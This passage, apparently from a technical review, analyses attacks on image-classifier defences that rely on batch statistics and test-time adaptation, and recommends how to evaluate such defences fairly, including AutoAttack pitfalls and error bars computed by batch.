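For a copy with features z, a second copy of the same image with features z⁺, and comparison images with features z_k, the loss is

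−log [ exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(cos(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σ_k exp(cos(z, z_k)/τ) ) ]

where cos is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant. Each comparison image pushes z away from itself, and the strength of the push depends on its share of the sum in the denominator. Suppose that τ is 0.2 and the two copies have a similarity of 0.8. Of 49 comparison images, 48 have a similarity of zero to z and one has a similarity of 0.6. That one image accounts for 16% of the sum, and each of the others for less than 1%. Whoever picks the comparison images can therefore influence how the defence changes the picture.

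Mao and colleagues' paper describes the other images as random images from a collection, but Croce and colleagues found that the released code takes them from the batch it is classifying. In an evaluation, the attacker has altered those images too. Mao and colleagues argue that even the strongest attacker can't manipulate the natural structure of an image, which the contrastive loss is supposed to measure. But in the released code, part of that loss comes from images the attacker has changed.

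According to Croce and colleagues, this arrangement "can both weaken the defense and attack". The attacker may weaken the defence by choosing comparison images that push the correction in a harmful direction. But the comparison images change at every step, so a gradient computed for one version of the batch may be wrong for the next, which can weaken the attack.

The defence takes about 407 times as long as the base model to make a prediction, and the original batches of 512 images needed several GPUs. Croce and colleagues cut the batch size to 50 to run their tests on one GPU. They warned that having fewer images to compare might hurt the defence. With 511 comparison images, the similar image in the example above would account for only 3% of the sum. But when they transferred attacks from the base model, as the original paper had, their results with the smaller batches almost matched the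 published ones.

| Test on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 | Batch size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from Mao and colleagues, CW attack transferred | 512 | 63.83% |
| APGD transferred from the base model | 50 | 63.9% |
| Base model alone, same APGD attack | – | 59.4% |
| Attack on the full defence, BPDA with 16 draws per step | 50 | 58.4% |
| Attack on the full defence, random seed fixed | 50 | 56.4% |

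The smaller batch is therefore unlikely to explain the drop to 58.4%, although only running the same attack with 512 images could rule it out. The defence seemed to add 4.5 points under transferred attacks but was slightly less robust than its base model when the attack targeted it directly.

Mao and colleagues had expected such an attack to fail. Their own defence-aware attack maximised the classification loss minus a multiple of the contrastive loss, so that the defence would have nothing to correct. They called the attacker's position "lose-lose" because keeping the contrastive loss low weakens the attack on the classifier. But as with closed-loop control, the attacker only needs to cause a wrong label and doesn't have to keep the defence's correction small.

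Croce and colleagues also checked whether altering the whole batch had given their attack an unfair advantage. They wrote a version of the defence that keeps the comparison images separate and hides them from the attacker. In this version, the defence's 4.5-point gain over the base model disappeared, even under transferred attacks.

This is surprising, since an attacker who may alter every image can also leave the comparison images alone, so the extra control can't make a well-designed attack weaker. The result probably arose because the transfer attack altered each image to fool the base model, without accounting for its second role as a comparison image for the others. The altered comparison images may therefore have helped the defence by accident.

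### Changing the label of an untouched image

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, make a network mislabel an image without altering it, by changing other images in the same batch. (This is not the group that designed runtime masking and cleansing.) Test-time adaptation, the family of methods from which Dent developed, helps networks cope with noise, blur, bad weather and other corruption. In its simplest form, it replaces the running statistics in batch normalisation with those of the current batch, so every image has some influence on the others.

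To see how this influence works, take a channel with one number per image and a batch of n images. Let x_i be the value for a malicious image, and let z_i and z_v be the normalised values for that image and for the victim. Then

∂z_v/∂x_i = −(1 + z_v · z_i) / (n · σ)

The 1 in the brackets comes from the shift in the mean, and the product comes from the change in the standard deviation σ. The derivation in the paper has a minus sign before the product, which appears to be a mistake. In a batch of 200, one image has little effect, but an attacker can move many images in the same direction.

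Suppose the benign values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the victim's value is 0.5. An attacker who controls 20% of the batch sets all the malicious values to 5. The mean rises to 1 and the standard deviation to about 2.2, so the victim's normalised value falls from 0.5 to −0.23. A ReLU would then remove a feature it would otherwise have kept. The same can happen at each of the 28 normalisation layers in the ResNet-26 used in these experiments.

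The attack of Wu and colleagues picks a victim and a wrong label, then repeats the following steps 500 times.

1. Run the whole batch through the network with freshly computed batch statistics.
2. Compute how far the victim's prediction is from the wrong label.
3. Backpropagate this loss to the pixels of the malicious images only.
4. Move those pixels by a small step that brings the victim's prediction closer to the wrong label.

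The loss depends on the malicious pixels only through the shared batch statistics, so the attacker has to rely entirely on gradients between images. In ordinary PGD on a batch, these gradients are a nuisance that can spoil a step.

Some adaptation methods, such as Dent, also update the scale and shift applied after normalisation. Wu and colleagues mostly ignored this update when computing the attack. Including it usually changed the success rate by less than one percentage point and took about ten times as long. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know which of these methods the operator uses.

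The table shows how often the network gave the victim the attacker's chosen label in batches of 200. The ranges cover six adaptation methods. The "-C" in a dataset's name marks a version with corrupted images.

| Malicious share of the batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | – | – | 58–81% |
| 5% | 23–26% | 26–47% | 93–99% |
| 10% | 46–55% | 72–94% | 100% |
| 20% | 83–93% | nearly 100% | – |

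Ten malicious images were almost always enough to give another image one particular label out of the 1,000 in ImageNet-C. The attacker can also aim to cause errors in general. With simple batch statistics and 10% of the images malicious, the error rate on untouched ImageNet-C images rose from 48% to 79%.

In these attacks, the malicious images could have any valid pixel values, so some might look odd to a person. However, with changes of at most 8/255, attacks using 32 malicious images out of 200 still succeeded almost every time on ImageNet-C. A more doubtful assumption is that the attacker can read all the other images in the batch, which might require an insider. Wu and colleagues suggest that an outsider could average the loss over many public images instead, much as EOT averages over noise.

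Going back to running statistics closes this path completely but removed the accuracy gains that adaptation is meant to provide. Blending running and batch statistics worked better. With 60% weight on the running statistics and an adversarially trained network, attacks using 20 malicious images succeeded about 20% of the time on ImageNet-C. With adversarial training alone, attacks using 32 malicious images still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Methods that adapt to each image separately avoid the problem, though they usually handle corruption less well.

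### Medians instead of means

In *MedBN*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replace the batch mean in each normalisation layer with the channel's median over all images and positions, because a single extreme value can move a mean arbitrarily far but can barely move a median. They prove that the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as the attacker controls less than half of the batch.

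That range can be wide. If the attacker controls 20% of the values and makes them all very large, the median moves to the 62.5th percentile of the benign values, because half of the batch must still lie below it and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. For normally distributed benign values, this is a shift of 0.32 standard deviations. The last column below gives the shift for the other shares. The success rates come from Park and colleagues, who attacked CIFAR-10-C in batches of 200.

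| Malicious share | Success with the mean | Success with the median | Largest shift of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21.6% | 7.1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 42.0% | 10.3% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 84.0% | 19.2% | 0.32 |
| 30% | 96.7% | 26.8% | 0.57 |
| 40% | 99.5% | 38.3% | 0.97 |

When there is no attack, the median raised the error rate only slightly, from 14.9% to 15.2% on CIFAR-10-C and from 66.6% to 69.6% on ImageNet-C. When 10% of the images in the batch were malicious, it cut the targeted attack's success rate on ImageNet-C from 98% to 0.4%.

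MedBN still has one weakness, because its variance is the mean of squared distances from the median. One extreme image can inflate the variance and shrink the other images' normalised features towards zero. Park and colleagues also tried using a median to compute the variance, which gave strong protection but reduced accuracy too much.

Another reason to be careful with the success rates is that some of MedBN's apparent protection may be gradient masking. A small change to any value other than the median doesn't move the median, so the median's derivative with respect to almost every value is zero. If a layer has 200 images with 64 positions each, only one of the 12,800 values in a channel passes a gradient through the median. The attacker can still follow the gradient through the variance, but much of the useful signal is missing.

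Park and colleagues' adaptive attack doesn't settle this. It added a term to keep the median of the malicious values close to the median of the benign ones. With this term, the attack's success rate fell from 18.4% to 7.5% against Tent with MedBN, and from 72.4% to 31.9% against Tent with ordinary batch normalisation. The term seems to have constrained the malicious images. BPDA would have been a more natural choice, using the real median in the forward pass and substituting the mean when computing the gradient.

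*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, from May 2026, comes close to such a test. Its attacker sends pictures to a shared service but can't see or change anyone else's. The attacker knows the published starting model, but not how the service adapts it. The attack targets other people's pictures that contain a trigger, such as small patches in the corners, which could be stickers on a real object. On CIFAR-10-C, the trigger led to the attacker's chosen label in only about 3% of cases when the batch contained no malicious images.

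The attacker first trains the attack on their own images. In each round, some images stand in for the victims' images and carry the trigger, some carry the changes being learned, and the rest stand in for ordinary users' images. The attack adjusts the changes until the triggered images get the chosen label while the predictions for the ordinary images stay about the same. Because the groups differ from round to round, the learned changes have to work in many different batches. On CIFAR-10-C, they succeeded in 79% to 96% of cases, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method.

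The attacker computed these images on a model with ordinary batch normalisation, where the gradients are smooth, and then sent them to a service that used MedBN. The attack still succeeded in 72% to 84% of cases. The paper attributes MedBN's earlier success mainly to gradient masking.

The experiment is too narrow to support that conclusion, because the attacker controlled half of the batch and the proof for the median no longer applies at that share. An attacker with half the values can shift the median almost as freely as the mean, so the attack might have worked even if MedBN protects well against smaller shares. Repeating the attack with smooth gradients and a malicious share of 20% would test this. Against ordinary batch normalisation, the attack's average success rate fell from about 60% when the malicious share varied evenly between 10% and 50% to about 38% when it was mostly near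 10%.

### Three attackers

An attacker who controls more of the batch can always imitate one who controls less. True robust accuracy therefore never rises as the attacker's control grows, and a result for a weak attacker provides little evidence about robustness to a stronger one. Which attacker is realistic depends on how the operator fills the batches.

**The attacker controls one image among benign ones.** This fits a busy public service that batches uploads from unrelated users, if each user can send only an occasional image. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* points out that users of a standard cloud service generally can't see each other's queries. The attacker must therefore find a change that works in most of the batches the image might join. The same threat model roughly fits a service that fills each batch with its own reference images. The attacker can study those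 images if they ship with the product, and then needs a change that works with only that one known set. If the images stay on the operator's server, the attacker can only guess what they look like.

This attacker is the easiest of the three to resist, and testing against it can make a defence look much better than the usual test does, as Dent's results with mixed batches showed.

**Some of the images.** An attacker can control part of a batch on a shared service by opening several accounts or sending many requests. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) assumes that the attacker can't choose where the malicious images fall in the stream, and reports significant damage even when they are a small part of it. Someone who sends 5% of the traffic will have about ten images in an average batch of 200, which was enough for Wu and colleagues to succeed almost every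 time on ImageNet-C. With batches of 16, about 44% would contain none of the attacker's images. But the attacker could send many requests at once. Forty uploads in the same second could make up a fifth of a batch of 200, or most of a smaller batch at a quiet hour.

This attacker may want to change the labels of other people's images. Robust accuracy, as researchers usually measure it, doesn't cover that case because it counts only mistakes on images the attacker has altered. A network could have high robust accuracy and still mislabel a clean image because of an image someone else uploaded in the same batch.

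An attacker controls **every image** in the batch if they run the model on their own computer, if the service processes their folder of pictures as a separate job, or if they upload a video and the service treats its frames as one batch. MedBN offers no real protection against such an attacker. The attacker can also choose the size and order of the batch. For example, they can send copies of one picture to switch off FSU's noise, or sort pictures by class, which made Dent+ perform worse than its base models.

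Evaluators often attack every picture in a test batch at once, which doesn't measure the worst this attacker can achieve. Each picture is then both a target and part of the background for the others. An attacker who cares about only one picture in a batch of 200 can use the other 199 solely to help fool the network on that one, even if the network labels those 199 correctly.

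## What a fair evaluation must hold fixed

Most advice on testing defences assumes that a network classifies each image separately. This advice still applies to modules that use batch statistics, but leaves out several settings that can change measured accuracy by ten points or more.

### Existing guidance

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat the threat model as part of the defence. Without one, they say, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also expect attackers to stay within the stated threat model. If a defence's designers claim robustness only when a single image in the batch is altered, an attack that alters the whole batch may be informative, but it doesn't break the defence. If they don't say how much of the batch an attacker may alter, nobody can tell whether such an attack falls within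 the threat model.

A defender may keep some information secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. Freshly drawn noise meets both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to the output doesn't, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. A permanent set of reference images would also be a poor secret, because it affects each prediction through a limited set of fixed statistics, which an attacker who has the weights could probably estimate from enough outputs. Drawing new reference images for each request would be safer.

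Carlini and colleagues' checklist includes several quick checks. An attack with many steps should succeed more often than an attack with one, and a larger perturbation bound should never make an attack less successful. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference once the attack has converged. If every pixel may change by half the brightness range, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. For a randomised defence, the evaluator should fix the randomness at one value, confirm that the attack succeeds, and then restore the randomness gradually.

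Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically, since an ineffective defence could pass every check. One check is that white-box attacks beat gradient-free ones. A randomised defence such as FSU could pass it merely because the noise also disrupts gradient-free attacks.

After their nine re-tests, Croce and colleagues added six recommendations for defences that adapt at prediction time:

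1. Transfer strong attacks from the base model, and include altered images that failed to fool it.
2. Use black-box attacks to check that the defence is more robust than its base model.
3. Attack the full defence with a strong gradient-based method, using several losses and restarts.
4. If the gradients fail, try several BPDA stand-ins.
5. Average over any randomness, or remove it by fixing the seed at each attack step.
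6. Design an attack for the specific defence, and expect it to do better than the standard ones.

No single attack worked best on all nine defences. Alfarra and colleagues' defence alters the image to make the network more confident in the label it already predicts. Its reported accuracy was 79.2%, but an attack that uses only predicted labels reduced this to 66.6%, the same as the base model's accuracy under that attack. Shi and colleagues' defence adjusts the image in several steps. An attack that averages gradients over the intermediate images reduced its accuracy from 51.02% to 3.7%. Four of the nine defences lost more than half their reported accuracy. Predictions with the defences took 2 to 518 times as long as with the base model.

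*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) avoids many of these difficulties by excluding three kinds of classifier from its ranking. Classifiers with zero gradients need either gradient-free attacks, which usually do worse, or a BPDA substitute, which is hard to standardise. Randomised classifiers may change their answer between runs, so the definition of robust accuracy differs for them, and EOT is not always enough. Differentiating through classifiers that run an optimisation loop during prediction is difficult or takes a lot of computation. The maintainers say they will lift these restrictions if reliable standard tests appear.

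For models that RobustBench accepts, AutoAttack issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level reached by the gradient-based attacks. When the paper appeared, only a k-winners-take-all network had triggered this warning. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered that network's accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

The paper defines a classifier as a function of one image, which rules out batch statistics in principle. But none of the three exclusions mentions the batch, so a deterministic module that uses batch statistics could satisfy all three.

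### Testing the attack on a planted example

If an attack fails, the evaluator needs to know whether it could have succeeded. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a test in which an adversarial example certainly exists:

1. Take a test image and sample random points around it, some well inside the allowed bound and at least one on its edge.
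2. Run all the points through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the features.
3. Train a new two-class linear layer that separates the inner points from the edge points. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the clean image. Every edge point is an adversarial example, so a competent attack should find one.
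5. Try about as many random points as the attack used, to see how hard the test is.

They count an attack as passing if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed.

In the evaluation of a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, the code did not freeze the batch normalisation statistics, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. The attack found an adversarial example for only 4% of the modified classifiers. Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found one for every modified classifier, and the defence's accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less. Since they made both changes together, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

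A flawed evaluation can still pass the test. One passed even though it attacked the network's predicted label instead of the true one, which sometimes corrected the network's mistake. The test can't detect this error because its new classifier labels every clean image correctly. Another passed because the test was too easy, with random points succeeding more than 75% of the time. To avoid this, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. The attack should then do much better than random points.

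Failing the test does not prove that a defence is weak. Tramèr and colleagues make a similar point about their re-tests, which assessed the original evaluations and did not aim to show that the underlying techniques had no merit.

The test needs a change for modules that use batch statistics. In step 2, the evaluator should insert the sampled points one at a time into a fixed set of ordinary images, and keep the same set during the attack. Putting all the sampled points into one batch would be faster, but they are near-copies of one picture, so FSU would add almost no noise and the test would examine a different network from the one in the evaluation. With the noise on, the planted example should get the wrong label on nearly every draw. Otherwise the attack might fail because the target was unreliable.

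### Settings that come with the batch

An evaluator can test whether a network depends on the batch by switching off any noise, classifying one image in two different batches and comparing the logits. Differences in the sixth or seventh significant digit are probably rounding error. If they are larger, the evaluation has to control the following settings.

| Setting | Why it matters | What to do |
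|---|---|---|
| Batch size | FSU adds no noise to a single image, and Dent's accuracy under attack fell by 21 points between batches of 1 and 256 | Test several sizes, including one |
| Composition | The mix of classes, and of clean and attacked images, changes the statistics | Publish the groupings and repeat with new ones |
| Source of the statistics | Running statistics treat each image separately, and batch statistics do not | Check every layer in the code |
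| Gradients through the statistics | Without them, the attack can't use the other images deliberately | Include them, and backpropagate only the target's loss when attacking one image |
| Module during the attack | Switching it off turns the attack into a transfer test | Run the attack both ways |
| Module at prediction | Switching it off shows what the trained weights achieve alone | Score the images both ways |
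| Noise seeds | A seed usually fixes the noise for a position in the batch, not for an image | Store the noise with each image, and score on new draws |
| Images already fooled | Removing them changes the statistics for the rest | Keep them in the batch |

Using the same seed doesn't guarantee that each image gets the same noise. A module typically draws one block of random numbers and assigns them by position, so if the third image leaves the batch, the fourth moves up and may get the third one's noise.

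### How AutoAttack regroups images

AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, and each one receives only the images that the network still classifies correctly. Before each attack, it regroups these images into new batches of 250 by default. If a network correctly classifies 8,500 of 10,000 clean images, and 5,000 of those survive the first attack, then the first attack runs on 34 batches and the second on 20, so most images are batched with different images the second time. For an ordinary classifier, this only saves time. If the network uses batch statistics, however, its output for an image depends on the rest of the batch, so successive attacks are run against different functions of the same image.

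The surviving images aren't a random sample. Croce and colleagues found that robustness varies widely between classes and was especially low for deer under the ℓ∞ bound. Later batches will tend to contain fewer deer, so the spread of values in any channel that responds to deer could change.

The other images in an image's batch can also change during a single attack. In Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks, Square Attack removes images that already fool the network before each new query. The library's version of APGD keeps the batch together during a run, but returns each image that fooled the network as it was at the last step where the network mislabelled it. Images that never fooled the network come back unchanged. Since the returned images can come from different steps, the network may never have processed the returned batch as a whole. AutoAttack classifies once the batch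 that each attack returns, and permanently counts every mislabelled image as broken.

When APGD in Torchattacks uses EOT with K = 20, it averages the gradient over 20 draws of the module's noise but takes the loss and predicted label from the last draw alone. A single draw that happens to cause a misclassification can therefore count as a success, however large K is. By default, Torchattacks also resets PyTorch's random seed to zero before the attack. If the module draws its noise from the same generator, repeated trials may reuse much of the same noise and look more consistent than they should.

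AutoAttack does not force an evaluator to deal with randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) points out that the package gives only an easy-to-miss warning when it detects a randomised defence. The package then recommends a version with only gradient-based attacks, which can fail if the gradients are masked. The warning also won't reveal batch dependence in a deterministic module, because repeating the same batch gives the same output.

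For FSU, there is a cheap way to keep the companions fixed when only one image is under attack. Suppose the layers before the module treat each image separately. The evaluator processes the B − 1 companions once and stores, for each channel, the sum T of their means and the sum Q of the squared means. If the attacked image has a channel mean of μ, then

S_μ² = (Q + μ²)/B − ((T + μ)/B)²

With companion means of 1, 2 and 3, T is 6 and Q is 14. An attacked image with a mean of 4 gives S_μ² = 7.5 − 6.25 = 1.25, so S_μ is 1.118, the same as when all four images go through the module together. The same method works for S_σ. The defended network is now a function of one image and its noise, so AutoAttack can regroup images without changing the result. If the attacker alters several images together, this method no longer works, and the evaluator has to keep the whole batch intact, including images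 the network already misclassifies.

### Comparing models and finding the worst case

A fair comparison of two models uses the same test images, perturbation bound, batch size, prediction rule and source for the other images in each batch. The attacks can differ. Carlini and colleagues note that no attack is strongest on every model, because each makes assumptions about the network. Running PGD with the same loss on both models may therefore only show which model is more vulnerable to that loss. In the tests of channel suppression, changing the weights in the attack's loss was enough to turn an apparent improvement into a decline. A fairer evaluation gives each model the same amount of computation for tuning attacks, then reports the result of the strongest attack on each.

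An attacker may choose the loss, the number of steps, the number of noise draws and any substitute for the gradient, and may compute gradients with the module switched off. Depending on the threat model, the attacker might also choose the other inputs in the batch, their order and the batch size. But the operator decides whether the module is on at prediction, so accuracy measured with it off at that stage is a useful diagnostic but not the defence's robust accuracy.

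When an evaluator runs several attacks, Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it, as AutoAttack does. This rule can understate accuracy when predictions depend on the rest of the batch. Suppose one attack on a batch of two images fools the network only on the first image, and another fools it only on the second. The rule gives 0% accuracy, although the network is 50% accurate on each attacked version of the batch. The 0% figure is correct if the attacker cares about one image at a time and can submit a different batch for each. If the attacker submits one batch and wants as many mistakes as possible, the evaluator should measure accuracy on each attacked version of the whole batch and keep the lowest.

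### A design that separates the effects

Wang and colleagues note that FSU can be used independently in training, attacking and predicting. It has no learned parameters, so an evaluator can switch it on or off without changing any weights. This makes a full comparison practical. The module can be on or off during the attack, and on or off at prediction. Each attacked image can then be scored with three kinds of companions:

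- the same clean images that were present during the attack;
- fresh clean images, averaged over many batches;
- images the attacker has chosen to help fool the network on this one.

This gives twelve combinations. The accuracies below are invented to show how to read such a table:

| Module during attack | Module at prediction | Same companions | Fresh companions | Attacker-chosen companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
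| Off | Off | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Off | On | 60% | 60% | 46% |
| On | Off | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| On | On | 57% | 63% | 44% |

Some of these results have to agree if the code is correct. With the module off throughout, the companions can't affect the results, so all three figures should be 46%. With the module on only during the attack, the same companions and fresh ones should give identical results. If they don't, another layer is using batch statistics.

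Accuracy under attack rises from 57% to 63% when the attacked images join fresh companions, so the attack partly relied on the particular batch. The usual evaluation would miss this, because it would only compare 57% with 46% and report a gain of 11 points. An attacker who can't predict the companions should average gradients over many possible batches. Even without that attack, 63% is too high an estimate for fresh companions, because the simpler attack with the module off already lowers accuracy to 60%. Taking the worst result for each image from both attacks might lower it further.

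The images made with the module on also fool the plain network less often, leaving 55% accuracy instead of 46%. This may mean noise is making the gradients less accurate, and increasing the number of draws would test this. The difference in accuracy doesn't prove it, because the attack targeted the network with the module on.

An attacker who controls the whole batch can fill it with copies of the attacked image, which switches off FSU's noise. Robust accuracy against this attacker therefore can't exceed that of the same trained network with the module off. This is why the attack made with the module off gives 46% in the last column, even when the module is on at prediction. When the module is also on during the attack, the attacker does slightly better, and the defence's apparent gain disappears.

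The design also needs a control that keeps the noise but removes the dependence on the batch. The evaluator can replace S_μ and S_σ with fixed values, averaged over clean training batches of the usual size. Each prediction then depends only on one image and its own noise, so the evaluator can run EOT without accounting for the other images in the batch. If this version had 58% accuracy under an equally strong attack, compared with 57% for the original, using the current batch's statistics would have added no robustness beyond that of ordinary noise of a similar size. If the original did much better, the evaluator should first check whether gradients through the statistics had weakened the attack.

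The closest control for Dent is to use running statistics and adapt to one image at a time. Freezing the normalisation statistics alone isn't enough, because the images would still share an update to γ and β.

Running the whole design on two networks, one trained with FSU and one without, would show whether a gain comes from the weights or from the module at prediction. Wang and colleagues' fine-tuned networks need separate runs because the module works differently during fine-tuning. It compares each attacked image with its clean version and restricts the random shift in each channel to the direction in which the attack moved the statistic. It can't do this at prediction, when no clean version is available.

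### Error bars by batch

When images in a batch share statistics, they may also share good or bad luck, and the usual error bars can then be far too small. Let p be the accuracy, n the number of images, m the batch size and ρ the correlation between the results of two images in the same batch, where each result is either right or wrong. The standard error of the accuracy is then

√( p(1 − p)/n · (1 + (m − 1)ρ) )

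With 10,000 independent images and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points. If the images are instead evaluated in ten batches of 1,000, and results within a batch have a correlation of 0.01, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 999 × 0.01, or about 11. The standard error rises to about 1.7 points, so the 10,000 images give an estimate only as precise as about 910 independent images would.

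| Images per batch | Standard error at ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 points |
| 10 | 0.52 points |
| 100 | 0.71 points |
| 1,000 | 1.66 points |

The correlation of 0.01 is an assumption. It might be much smaller for FSU in large random batches, because S_μ varies little between batches and each image gets its own noise. It could be larger for Dent, where the whole batch shares one update, or for any attack that alters the images jointly.

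An evaluator can estimate the standard error without knowing ρ by dividing the standard deviation of the batch accuracies by the square root of the number of batches. In the example with ten batches, the batch accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, compared with 1.6 if the images were independent. Ten batches give only a rough estimate of that spread, so a 95% interval should extend about 2.26 standard errors each way instead of 1.96. This gives an interval of ±3.8 points, compared with ±1.0 if the images are treated as independent.

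Repeating the evaluation with different noise doesn't solve this if the images stay grouped into the same batches. Shuffling the test set into new batches shows how much the grouping matters, but every shuffle uses the same 10,000 images, so ten shuffles don't amount to 100 independent batches. The calculation by batch also requires images to stay in their assigned batches. AutoAttack regroups them, so the evaluator has to run it on each batch separately.

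Two models are easier to compare if they classify the same batches. The evaluator can subtract one model's accuracy from the other's on each batch and compute the standard error of the differences. Suppose both models' accuracies vary by 5.2 points between batches, with a correlation of 0.9 between the models. The difference then has a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with 2.3 if each model had separate batches. A two-point gain would be strong evidence of a real difference with shared batches, but almost no evidence with separate ones.
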